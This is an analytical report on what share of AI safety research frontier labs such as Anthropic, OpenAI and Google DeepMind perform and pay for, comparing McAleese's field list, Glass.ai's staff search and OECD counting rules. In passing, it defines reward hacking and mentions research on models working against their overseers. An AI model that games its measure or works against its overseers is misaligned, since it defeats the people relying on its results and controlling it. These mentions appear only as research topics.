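# How much AI safety research is done and paid for inside frontier AI companies

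## What is being counted, and what would a lab's share of it mean?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, and above all how to keep very capable systems under human control. It is done inside the companies that build those systems, and also in nonprofits, universities, government institutes and small firms. Nobody knows exactly how large the companies' share is, because no statistical office tracks the field and the companies do not publish how many people work on it. Anyone who wants a figure has to estimate it from staff profiles, author lists and grant records, and the result depends heavily on what they decide to count.

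### The labs and everyone else

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Nearly every count includes Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Some also include Meta and xAI. SpaceX now owns xAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*.

Google DeepMind has the simplest finances of the three. Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns it and funds it, mostly with advertising revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic get their money from investors and customers. OpenAI sells subscriptions and access to its models, and has taken billions of dollars from Microsoft and others. Tom's Hardware reported that by June 2026 it was also moving to raise capital from retail investors.

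Anthropic's mix of customer and investor money is now public. On 26 October 2026 the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a US company needs before it can sell shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports revenue of $386 million and an operating loss of $2.98 billion in 2024. Revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, with a loss of $8.06 billion, and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, with a loss of $693 million. Revenue plus operating loss gives operating costs, so customers covered about 11% of Anthropic's costs in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 96% in the first half of 2026 (our arithmetic). In effect, investors paid most of a safety researcher's salary there in 2024, and customers pay nearly all of it now. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company has raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131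 billion on hand.

Outside the labs, four kinds of organization do safety research. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, studies how to use a model safely even if the model is working against its overseers. The Center for Human-Compatible AI is a university group at Berkeley. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests new models for dangerous abilities. Goodfire is a start-up that hopes to make a business of interpretability, which means working out what goes on inside a model when it produces an answer.

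### What counts as safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic, gave the field its early technical agenda. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists the five problems in it:

- negative side effects, or damage that a system does on the way to its goal
- reward hacking, where a system scores well on the measure without doing the task
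- scalable oversight, or how people can supervise more work than they can check
- safe exploration, or trying new actions without disaster
- robustness to distributional shift, which means behaving well in situations unlike the training data

Safety research in the narrow sense grew out of that list. It aims to reduce large-scale harm from advanced AI and includes alignment (getting a system to pursue what people intend), interpretability, oversight and tests for dangerous capabilities. Safety work in the broad sense also includes security, abuse prevention, user wellbeing, product safeguards and similar tasks.

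Even the narrow sense of AI safety has changed over time. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), the field began with alignment and later expanded to include technical governance and system safety, partly in response to critics who thought it focused too much on technology. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that work on understanding models, including interpretability, fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the most theoretical branch, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%.

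The 2020 percentages probably rest on very few papers (19 and 6 out of 34 would give 55.9% and 17.6%, by our arithmetic), so we put little weight on the exact size of the fall. The direction is easier to believe, because *Whose Safety?* links it to the spread of chat models, which researchers could attack and defend. But much of that newer work is close to ordinary product safeguards. A count of "safety papers" in 2025 therefore covers a different mix of work from a count in 2020, even if both counters believe they are using the narrow sense.

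Three jobs show where the line falls.

An interpretability researcher at a lab is in on either definition.

A security engineer who keeps intruders from copying a company's models counts only under the wide definition. A stolen model might do enormous harm, which is a fair reason to value the job, but the daily work is defending a network, as it would be at a bank. If the same engineer spends the week finding ways to trick the model into misbehaving, that is robustness research and belongs in the narrow count. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* treats AI security as a related field that adapts safety concerns to present-day systems, which puts it very close to the border between the two definitions.

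Someone who reduces harm to distressed chatbot users also counts only under the wide definition. The work may well prevent deaths this year, but it does not address large-scale harm from advanced AI unless it turns into more general research, such as research on why training makes a model agree with whatever a user believes. The classification depends on the task in each case, but a person counting from the outside usually sees only a job title.

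### Heads and hours

Many people do safety research for part of their week, so a headcount can mislead. The usual remedy is to count full-time equivalents (FTEs), so that several part-timers can add up to one full-time worker. National statistical offices measure research and development (R&D) using the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, which gives the standard definition of FTE as the hours actually spent on research in a period divided by the hours conventionally worked in that period.

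A university group might have a professor who spends two days a week on safety, three doctoral students who work on it full time and an engineer who spends one day a week on it. That group has five people but only 0.4 + 3 + 0.2 = 3.6 full-time equivalents (FTE). A lab team of five who work only on safety would make up half of the combined headcount but 58% of the FTE (5 out of 8.6). If part-time work is more common outside the labs, which seems likely given how universities run, headcounts understate the labs' share.

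The OECD warns that counting only people whose main job is research gives too low a total, while counting everyone who does any research gives one that is too high. Its manual caps each person at one full-time equivalent (FTE) and advises caution in counting anyone who spends less than a tenth of the year on research, or about 20 working days. The cap matters for academics who also consult for companies, because each employer may report the same person. A professor who spends Fridays at a lab should count as 0.2 FTE for the lab and at most 0.8 for the university.

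### The share

Write L for the amount of safety research at the labs and O for the amount everywhere else. Then

share = L / (L + O)

L and O can be measured in people, papers or dollars, but both must be measured in the same unit and under the same definition of safety. It is easy to mix definitions by mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the labs have 200 people working on safety under a narrow definition and 600 under a wide one, and that the rest of the world has 600 and 1,800.

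| | O narrow (600) | O wide (1,800) |
|---|---|---|
| L narrow (200) | 25% | 10% |
| L wide (600) | 50% | 25% |

Either definition, if the counter sticks to it, gives 25%. Setting a wide L against a narrow O doubles the share to 50%, though nobody has miscounted anything. The reverse mistake cuts it to 10%. (In reality the two consistent answers need not agree. The numbers above are chosen so that the whole difference comes from the mismatch.)

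Comparing a wide count inside a company with a narrow count outside it is the easier mistake to make. A search of a company's staff for safety roles finds security engineers and wellbeing specialists as well as alignment researchers. A list of the world's AI safety organisations covers groups that took that name because they work on the narrow problem, and it leaves out the many people who do security or abuse prevention at ordinary software firms.

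Dividing top and bottom by L gives share = 1 / (1 + O/L), so the share depends only on the ratio of O to L. Missing half of the outside researchers therefore has the same effect on the share as counting every lab researcher twice. With the narrow figures above, either error raises it from 25% to 40%. Estimating the share well requires counting outside researchers as carefully as lab staff, although much of the effort in this subject goes into finding lab staff.

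### Who does the work and who pays for it

The share of all safety research that lab staff carry out (the performed share) differs from the share that labs pay for, whoever carries it out (the paid share).

Official research statistics have long distinguished between who does research and who pays for it. The OECD sorts performers into business, government, higher education and private nonprofits. It asks each organisation what research it carried out, where the money came from, and what research it paid others to do. The results go into a grid, with performers along one side and funders along the other.

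The amount of research an institution performs can differ greatly from the amount it funds. In 2015, according to the National Science Foundation, American universities and colleges performed $64 billion of R&D and funded $17 billion, while the federal government performed $54 billion and funded $121 billion. The universities' share of the national total of roughly $495 billion was therefore 13% by performance and 3% by funding (our arithmetic).

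For AI safety, four cases cover most of the ground. The costs in the table are invented.

| Case | Cost | Performed by a lab? | Paid for by a lab? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab staff on the lab's own budget | $60m | yes | yes |
| University paper on a lab grant | $10m | no | yes |
| Nonprofit on a foundation grant | $20m | no | no |
| Government institute on taxes | $10m | no | no |

In this example, the labs' performed share is 60% and their paid share is 70%. The difference comes from the university paper, which was done outside the labs with lab money. A government contract for safety work inside a lab would have the opposite effect, since the lab would do the research and taxpayers would fund it. Unless such contracts exceed the labs' grants to others, the paid share will be at least as large as the performed share.

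Research that Anthropic funds with investors' money counts as paid for by Anthropic, because the money is Anthropic's to spend. The OECD treats the individual enterprise as the unit, so if Google DeepMind reported as a separate enterprise, money from the rest of Alphabet would count as outside funding. That makes sense for tracing flows within multinationals, but it would produce the odd result that Google DeepMind pays for little of its own research. When calculating the share of safety research that labs pay for, it is more sensible to treat Alphabet and Google DeepMind as one payer.

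Even when the conventions are settled, the total that funders report giving rarely matches the total that performers report spending. Most of the reasons the OECD lists apply fairly well to AI safety. A lab may announce a grant today that a university spends over the next three years. It may pay into a joint fund, whose grantees name the fund as their sponsor instead of the lab. Or it may call a project safety research when the university records it as machine learning. The OECD prefers totals built from performers' reports, since performers know what they did with the money and when, and it asks statisticians to publish the gap between the two totals where they can. AI safety has no such survey of performers, so estimates of the share labs pay for rely on grant announcements, which have these timing and labelling problems.

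### People, papers, money

There are three things to put into the formula, and each leaves something out.

Counting people ignores their resources, so a researcher with thousands of chips and a researcher with a laptop each count as one FTE.

Counting papers ignores whatever a lab learns and keeps to itself, which may include its most useful work on its own unreleased models.

Measuring spending includes chips and secret projects, at least in principle, but it also reflects differences in pay. If a lab researcher is paid as much as five university doctoral students, that researcher counts five times as much as each student.

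## What share of the field's researchers do lists of safety organisations place inside the labs?

In the most detailed public list of people who work on AI safety, about 15% of the technical researchers work inside the labs. The list is in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which Stephen McAleese posted in September 2025 to measure how fast the field was growing. He doesn't give the labs' share, so we calculated all the shares below from his rows.

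### How McAleese counted

McAleese searched for organisations using Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. Ryan Kidd of MATS, which trains new safety researchers, gave him further data. For each organisation, he checked the team page, LinkedIn, and its publications and their authors. From this he made what he calls "an intuitive guess" at the number of FTEs.

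This is a field-side count, which starts from a list of safety organisations and estimates the staff of each. McAleese kept two lists. The technical list covers alignment, interpretability, evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do) and similar research, and totals about 600 FTEs. The other covers policy, governance and advocacy, and totals about 500. His 2022 estimates were 300 and 100.

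For the labs, he relied on research agendas and published work because, unlike a small nonprofit, a company with thousands of employees has no team page that names nearly all its safety staff. He counted teams that spend all their time on technical safety or interpretability, such as Google DeepMind's Mechanistic Interpretability Team. That leaves out anyone at a lab who works on safety for part of the week, and he concedes that there could be a lot of them.

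The list probably counts staff more generously at organisations outside the labs. One reader pointed out that not every employee of a safety organisation works on safety, so a nonprofit's total may well include its accountant, while Anthropic's total certainly leaves its accountants out. This difference slightly lowers the labs' share.

### The labs' rows

The technical list places 90 FTEs at four companies that train large general models: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. It does not include xAI. McAleese posted two editions of the count, and the 90 FTEs are 14.5% of the 620 active technical FTEs in one and 14.9% of the 604 in the corrected one. The three main labs, excluding Meta, have 85 FTEs, about 14% of either total.

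(The table in both editions ends with a total of 645. Anyone who divides by that also gets 14%, but it includes 25 FTEs at three groups that McAleese marks as closed in 2024.)

The UK's AI Security Institute has the most FTEs on the list, with 50, more than Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own, has 31, and Google DeepMind has 30. OpenAI and David Krueger's university research group each have 15.

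On the non-technical list, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have 10 FTEs each, together 4% of the list's 489. The big employers on it are the European AI Office, with 50, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, with 40. Across both lists, the labs have 110 of 1,093 FTEs, about 10%. The technical figure is the better guide to research, because much of the non-technical list consists of people who regulate or campaign, including 20 FTEs at Pause AI, a protest group.

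The table's categories are useful for small groups that do one thing, but they are close to meaningless for the labs because McAleese gives each organisation only one. They are therefore no guide to the labs' share of each branch of research. Anthropic's 40 FTEs are a third of the 122 listed under interpretability, but they include everyone at the company who works on alignment or oversight. Google DeepMind's interpretability team is listed under "misc".

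### Everyone else

McAleese's table does not give the legal form of each organisation, so the sorting here is ours, from the corrected edition.

| Type | Organisations | FTEs | Share of 604 (our arithmetic) | Largest rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits | 32 | 254 | 42% | METR 31, Apart Research 30, MATS 20 |
| Universities | 17 | 136 | 23% | Stanford Center for AI Safety 20, Krueger's group 15 |
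| Frontier labs | 4 | 90 | 15% | Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30 |
| Start-ups | 11 | 73 | 12% | Goodfire 29, Conjecture 10 |
| Government | 2 | 51 | 8% | UK AI Security Institute 50 |

The division between nonprofits and start-ups is the least certain, because young research groups look much alike from outside and some change their legal form as they grow. A few individuals are also hard to classify. Roman Yampolskiy, a professor, and Steven Byrnes, a researcher, each have their own row, with Yampolskiy under universities and Byrnes under nonprofits. Moving people between these categories would not change the labs' 15% share, because all of the categories are outside the labs.

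The labs' share does depend on which organisations belong on the list. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a 2026 guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, names MATS, Constellation, LISA and Harvard's AI Safety Student Team as examples of fieldbuilding, which here means recruiting and training people for the field and giving them places to work. MATS runs fellowships, and Constellation and LISA run shared offices. The four together have 53 FTEs on McAleese's technical list, and removing them would raise the labs' share to 16%.

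There is also a case for counting trainees. The fieldbuilding organisations Kairos and Constellation estimate that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026. If each works full time for three months (our assumption), that comes to 500 FTEs, nearly as many as the 514 on the whole technical list outside the labs. Adding them would roughly halve the labs' share, to about 8%, so the result depends heavily on whether trainees are counted. We would not add them for 2025, because the estimate is for a later year and a three-month trainee is not obviously a researcher.

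The table also has five organisations in a category called AI security, with 21 FTEs in total. Some are start-ups that sell protection for other companies' AI products. This is safety work in the broad sense, but a lab employee who did the same job on the lab's own product would probably not be counted in the lab's row. Removing all five organisations raises the labs' share from 14.9% to 15.4%.

McAleese's FTEs for university groups are probably closer to headcounts, because neither team pages nor LinkedIn show how people divide their time. If the people in those 17 groups spent half their research time on safety, the groups would have 68 FTEs instead of 136, and the labs' share would be 17%.

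### What readers thought was wrong

Several readers of the two editions knew some of the organisations from the inside, and their corrections point in different directions.

One reader was surprised at how few people McAleese had counted at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another thought DeepMind's safety team already had 40 or more. McAleese replied that he had counted full-time teams based on their agendas and output, and that his figures could be too low because both companies had been growing fast.

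McAleese's figure of 30 for DeepMind is consistent with the company's own description, but so is a much higher number. In August 2024 a member of its safety team said anything between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundary. Neither number included people who worked on present-day safety or adversarial robustness. The team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 up to that point. One more year of growth at 37% would have brought it to between 41 and 69 people by the time of McAleese's count. Changing only DeepMind's figure to that range would put the labs' share at 16% to 20%.

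The boundary has since become harder to draw. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that in 2024 their team did much of the work on DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy for severe risks from its models. Two years later, they write, that work had spread to a large number of teams across Google. Counting only the core team would miss most of the people involved, but including them all would add staff whose main job is something else.

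The page *Google Deepmind*, on the website of an annual review of technical safety research, lists seven safety groups at the company, including interpretability, amplified oversight (a form of scalable oversight) and loss of control. Thirty FTEs would be about four people per group. But one of the groups handles mitigations such as banning accounts and training models to refuse requests, and much of that is safety work only in the wide sense, which McAleese was not trying to count. The row is also a year old. Farquhar and Shah (2026) write in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that the core team was recruiting in all of its research areas this summer.

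A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI made the opposite complaint, that the list misses people outside the labs. The researcher thought McAleese had counted "the number of people working at AI safety organizations", while much safety work happens in places that do not use that label, especially universities. The list also omitted Chinese groups, including some that do use the label. McAleese had given the Center itself 10 FTEs, but the researcher thought 18 was about right for technical staff.

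McAleese agreed with most of this. He gave the example of someone who considers herself a language model researcher and splits her time between ordinary benchmarking and new alignment methods. She would not be on his list, and he said he might add a category for people like her. In 2024, he had already guessed, in reply to a forum user called Vaipan, that safety research in universities had grown faster than the new organisations he was tracking.

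Adding these people lowers the labs' share, unless the labs have just as many of their own. The labs do have some, such as the teams that train a chat model to behave well after its initial training. These teams do work that university researchers would publish as alignment research, but few of their members have "safety" in their job titles. Nobody has counted either group properly, but we think the one outside the labs is probably larger, because there are so many universities.

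Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs research hackathons, appeared twice in the first edition, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in another. A reader asked whether one row was for staff and the other for volunteers. McAleese said it was just a mistake, and the corrected edition has a single row of 30. The correction raises the labs' share by less than half a percentage point. (The rows of the first edition actually add up to 624, by our count, so its stated total of 620 was slightly off as well.)

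A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge saw no reason for the non-technical list to include Google DeepMind but leave out other labs with governance teams. McAleese promised to add more labs. The posted table includes OpenAI and DeepMind but still omits Anthropic. Adding Anthropic with 10 FTEs would raise the labs' share of that list from 4% to 6%. McAleese may already have made a similar addition, because the text of the corrected edition refers to 49 organisations and 500 FTEs, while its table still has 45 and 489.

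The same researcher thought that 25 FTEs was far too high a count for the Centre, because only about a quarter of its work concerns the governance of very powerful AI. The researcher also suspected that other broad institutes were overcounted. McAleese accepted that he might have overestimated some of them. Counting 6 FTEs for the Centre rather than 25 would also raise the labs' share, though only from 4.1% to 4.3%.

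### How large is the undercount?

Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years keep going up. His 2022 work implied fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, and his 2025 work implies more than 100. If he keeps finding people he had missed in earlier years, he is probably missing people now. The reader put the current undercount at 50 to 100%.

Part of the rise comes from a change in McAleese's assumptions. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily to its current size. In 2025 he assumed that each had its current size from the day it opened, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in his data for 2010. He agrees that this makes the early years too high. But he also says that the new list contains more organisations, which is the kind of revision the reader had in mind, so the count for 2025 is probably somewhat low.

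How an undercount affects the labs' share depends on where the missing people work. If the true technical total were 906, 50% higher than McAleese's count, and all 302 missing people worked outside the labs, the labs' share would fall from 15% to 10%. If they all worked inside, it would rise to 43%. If McAleese missed the same proportion inside and outside the labs, it would stay at 15%.

| Change to the technical list | Labs | Outside | Labs' share (our arithmetic) |
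|---|---|---|---|
| None (corrected edition) | 90 | 514 | 14.9% |
| Apart Research in twice (first edition) | 90 | 530 | 14.5% |
| Without the four fieldbuilding rows | 90 | 461 | 16.3% |
| Google DeepMind at 40 | 100 | 514 | 16.3% |
| Google DeepMind at 69 | 129 | 514 | 20.1% |
| Twice as many people at every lab | 180 | 514 | 25.9% |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI at 18 | 90 | 522 | 14.7% |
| Twice as many people outside the labs | 90 | 1,028 | 8.1% |

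Correcting any single row would hardly change the labs' share, except possibly DeepMind's. The share would change a lot only if McAleese's count were wrong by a large factor for either the labs or the outside organisations and roughly right for the other. For the labs to make up half of the technical field, with the outside rows unchanged, they would need 514 FTEs, nearly six times his figure.

Readers have given two technical rows something like an informed check. By their figures, Google DeepMind's count should be at least a third higher (40 or more instead of 30) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI's should be 80% higher (18 instead of 10). Scaling up all the labs by a third and everyone else by 80% would give the labs a share of 11% or 12%. One row on each side is far too little to base an estimate on, and we mention the calculation mainly because people's first reaction to this list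 is usually that the labs look too small. They do, but so does at least one university group, by a larger factor.

### Other totals

McAleese's list was still the standard reference in 2026. 80,000 Hours writes in its fieldbuilding guide that over a thousand people were working full time on the risks of advanced AI by 2025, but the footnote leads back to McAleese, so this is not independent support.

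The same guide reports that BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, has taught more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full-time in AI safety. If the whole field had only McAleese's 1,100 people, technical and non-technical, BlueDot's former students would hold about 90% of the jobs. That seems unlikely, because BlueDot has existed only since 2021 and many senior researchers were in the field long before then. Either BlueDot defines an AI safety job more loosely than McAleese does, or the field is a good deal larger than his list, and probably both are true.

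In February 2026, 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* said the total of 1,100 may be an undercount because it includes only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as AI safety. The article estimates that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do), but it gives no list or breakdown by employer.

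Wide uncertainty is normal for estimates on this subject. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, gave an earlier 80,000 Hours estimate of 400 people, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000. Scaled to McAleese's 1,100, that interval would run from 550 to 2,750, which puts "a few thousand" at or just beyond the upper end.

Dividing the labs' 110 FTEs by 3,000 gives a share of under 4%, but this is misleading because 80,000 Hours' broader definition would also count more lab staff. It is hard to tell how many more from a list of organisations. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) reports a rough estimate that the leading labs have about as many safety staff as would fit on one transatlantic flight. The comparison is meant to make the number sound small, but it is still several times McAleese's 90.

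## How many safety staff do the labs have when their own workforces are searched?

Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked the firm to search after the leading labs declined to tell her how many people they employed on safety. She reported the result in her column of 18 March 2026, which Mint carried in full. The four companies had an estimated 11,000 or more employees, so about 3.4% of their staff worked on safety (our arithmetic).

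This company-side count starts from each company's whole workforce and identifies the safety staff in it. Of the 373 safety staff counted at the four companies, 119 were at Anthropic. The other 254 were at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, for which the column has no separate figures.

Probably few of those 254 were at xAI. A former employee told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns and frustration*. This is the view of one anonymous person, whose complaint was partly about what xAI's chatbot, Grok, would produce. xAI may well have had people with safety in their job titles whom the former employee thought useless.

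### How Glass.ai searched

Glass.ai crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for staff doing safety-related work. Olson says this included aligning AI tools with human values, keeping them secure and making sure they don't send users into psychosis. That is safety work in the wide sense, and only the alignment work is clearly safety research in the narrow sense.

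To give the companies the benefit of the doubt, Glass.ai also counted some people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", as well as safety fellows on temporary contracts and people who take part in bug bounties. Companies pay bug bounties to people who report flaws in their products. Most of these people work elsewhere, so it is odd to include them in a count of full-time staff. The fellows fit better, since many do narrow research, but a fellow who stays for six months is half an FTE over the year. The column doesn't break the 373 down by type of job, so readers can't subtract these groups.

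The generic titles, by contrast, can make the count too low. OpenAI and Anthropic call researchers and engineers of all kinds "member of technical staff", and Glass.ai can't have counted everyone with that title, or it would have found far more than 373 people. It presumably relied on other information about each person, so it would have missed a full-time alignment researcher whose profile gives only the job title. Olson accepts that the search probably missed relevant staff at every company.

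A search of Google DeepMind's workforce will also miss the teams elsewhere in Google that now do some of its work on severe risks.

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing allows a partial check. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that the company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026. We estimate that it had about 3,100 in mid-March 2026 if it grew by a constant percentage each month, or about 4,000 if it added the same number each month. The 119 safety staff counted by Glass.ai would then be between 3.0% and 3.8% of Anthropic's staff, about the same as the 3.4% for all four companies. We found this a little surprising, because Anthropic presents itself as the safety-focused lab.

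But the comparison is unreliable, because Glass.ai may have used a lower total for Anthropic. Outside estimates of the company's size have been badly out of date before. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* repeats a Fortune report of 1 November 2026 that Anthropic had "more than 2,500 employees", less than half the number in the filing from a few days earlier. If Glass.ai's 11,000 included only 2,500 people at Anthropic, the 119 safety staff there would be 4.8% of the company, and the other 254 would be 3.0% of the rest. And if Glass.ai undercounted Anthropic's safety staff by the same proportion as Fortune undercounted its total staff, Anthropic would have about 250 safety staff.

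Glass.ai could estimate fairly easily how many people its searches miss. It could search for every Anthropic employee, in any job, as of 30 September 2026 and compare the result with the company's headcount of 5,300. If it found 3,500, about two thirds, it would multiply its safety count for the same date by about 1.5. This assumes that safety staff are as easy to find online as everyone else, so the corrected count could be too high or too low. Researchers are easier to find because they publish papers and give conference talks, but security staff may prefer to avoid leaving a public trace.

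### What the labs said

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that the estimates were too low, but none of them offered a better number. xAI didn't answer her emails.

OpenAI said it had large and growing teams working on safety. Google DeepMind said an "extensive team" contributed to safety work across the company. In the reply that Mint printed, Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams, "not siloed into one function", and that the figure of 119 materially understated the number of people "whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI".

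Anthropic's phrase, reducing risks from advanced AI, is close to the narrow definition of safety work, while Glass.ai had used the wide one. Taken literally, Anthropic was claiming to have well over 119 people in narrow safety work, when McAleese had put the number at 40 FTEs six months earlier. But whoever wrote the reply may have been using the phrase loosely, to include the security and safeguards teams.

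Even if safety is part of every team's work, that work is hard to turn into a headcount. Assuming Anthropic had 3,500 staff in March 2026, Glass.ai counted 119 of them and left out 3,381. If each person left out spent 5% of their time on safety, or two hours in a 40-hour week, they would add 169 FTEs, more than the dedicated staff, and bring the total to 288. But each person's time would fall below a tenth of a year, the level under which the OECD advises caution. Much of the work would also be something like an engineer checking that a new feature refuses dangerous requests, which is useful but isn't research.

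"Embedded" can also refer to what a company's staff believe. The Free Press Journal, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Hiring people who would accept that outcome might make the company behave better in a crisis, but it doesn't increase the amount of safety research.

To check the reply, an outsider would need Anthropic to disclose:

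- the number of people on each team whose main job is safety, with a sentence on what the team does
- the definition of safety it used, applied in the same way to every team
- an estimate, from a survey or time records, of the hours that everyone else spends on safety
- how many of the people counted are fellows, contractors or staff of other firms
- the total number of employees on the same date

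Team-level numbers alone would settle most of the disagreement, because readers could then calculate the total with or without security and user wellbeing.

In August 2024, a member of Google DeepMind's safety team disclosed its size, 30 to 50 people, and its growth rates. At the rate it was then growing, the team would have had about 50 to 80 people by March 2026 (our arithmetic). We know of no lab that has given a comparable number since. Companies might reasonably worry that a rival could learn something from the size of each team, or that journalists will call any number small relative to the total workforce, but Google DeepMind's example suggests that the risk isn't very great.

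OpenAI has been less forthcoming. The best-known figure about its safety staff comes from a former employee, who said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that nearly half of those working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left. That figure can't be used in the calculation here because the original number of staff is unknown.

Since Olson wrote to Anthropic, it has become a public company worth $1 trillion, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Under US rules, public companies generally report their total number of employees every year, which is where the 5,300 figure comes from. The rules don't require a breakdown by purpose, so a safety headcount will appear only if Anthropic decides to publish one.

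### What the job adverts show

The labs' hiring pages are one of the few other public sources on what their staff do. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, reviewed the leading labs' open roles in early March 2026, a couple of weeks before Olson's column. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related jobs made up 31% and 28% (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*).

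Research here means all research, most of which presumably goes into making models more capable. Denain and Hutcheson don't report safety roles separately. They found 21 roles at OpenAI related to designing its own chips, which were 3% of its listings, so we calculate that OpenAI had about 700 listings, about 50 of them for research. Safety research roles were some part of those 50, unless Epoch put some safety roles in another category.

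Job adverts don't show the make-up of the labs' staff. Denain and Hutcheson warn that adverts are for roles a company wants to fill, so a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing or might not exist yet. A single advert for a research engineer might also lead to one hire, ten or none. We suspect that counting adverts makes research look smaller than it is, because a company that wants salespeople in Tokyo and Seoul will probably post two adverts, while one general advert can cover a whole intake of researchers.

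The adverts are more useful for interpreting Olson's percentage. Sales and related jobs had risen from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles within a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Each salesperson who joins lowers the proportion of staff who work on safety without changing the amount of safety work. If Anthropic had still had 119 safety staff in September 2026, they would have been 2.2% of its workforce. Keeping the proportion steady would have required between 160 and 200.

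For this reason the 3.4% is a poor measure of how seriously the labs take safety, though Olson's column relies on it. She calls spending on safety roles a "rounding error" next to the money spent on making the systems more powerful. But most of the 11,000 employees don't work on that either, since they include salespeople, lawyers, recruiters and the people who keep the servers running. The ratio of safety researchers to capabilities researchers would be a fairer test, but we have not seen a count of capabilities researchers.

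Two of Olson's other examples show that headcount is a poor measure of research results. Olson treats the fact that Anthropic's constitution, the 84-page document of moral guidelines for Claude, had one main author as a sign of thin investment. But she also writes that a core team of roughly a dozen people, at a company of about 4,000, did most of the work on protein folding that won DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. The labs' share of safety researchers could therefore be quite different from their share of the useful results.

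### Why Glass.ai found four times as many people

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* reports 90 technical FTEs at the labs, while Glass.ai found 373 people. The gap varies by company.

| Company | McAleese, September 2025 | Glass.ai, March 2026 | Ratio (our arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | 119 | 3.0 |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 45 | 254, including xAI | up to 5.6 |
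| Meta | 5 | not searched | |
| All | 90 | 373 | 4.1 |

The choice of companies explains very little of the difference. Glass.ai searched xAI and left out Meta, while McAleese did the opposite, but neither xAI nor Meta is likely to have had many safety staff.

Part of the gap comes from policy and governance staff, whom McAleese put on his other list. Glass.ai's broad search probably picked up some of them, so it may be fairer to compare its 373 with the labs' 110 FTEs across both of his lists, a ratio of 3.4.

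The labs were also hiring fast in the six months between the two counts. Going by the two totals in its filing, Anthropic's total staff would have grown by roughly 50% to 65% in that time. If its safety staff grew at the same rate, McAleese's 40 would have become about 60 to 65 by March 2026. Glass.ai counted 119, about twice as many. The wider definition and different search method must account for the rest of the gap, but we can't tell how much each contributed without a list of the 119 people.

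There is more to explain at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. We think the definition explains much of it, because both companies serve enormous numbers of ordinary users and so need many people to deal with abuse and with users in distress, while Anthropic sells more to businesses. But McAleese's figure of 15 FTEs for OpenAI may also be too low. If Google DeepMind's core team had about 50 to 80 people by then, as its earlier growth suggests, that leaves about 170 to 200 people across OpenAI, xAI and the rest of DeepMind. Nearly all of them would have to be in wide safety work for McAleese's OpenAI figure to be right.

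The searches would produce different counts even if they used the same definition. McAleese worked from agendas and publications, and so was bound to miss people whose work stays inside the company. Glass.ai searched for individuals, so it could find people who had never written a paper, but it could also count people whose LinkedIn profiles overstated their safety work.

### What this does to the labs' share

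In the first edition of McAleese's technical list, the labs had about 15%, with 90 FTEs against 530 everywhere else. Replacing the 90 with Glass.ai's 373, and leaving the 530 alone, gives

373 / (373 + 530) = 41%

(Using the 514 from his corrected edition would give 42%.) So changing the source for one of the two numbers nearly triples the labs' estimated share of the field.

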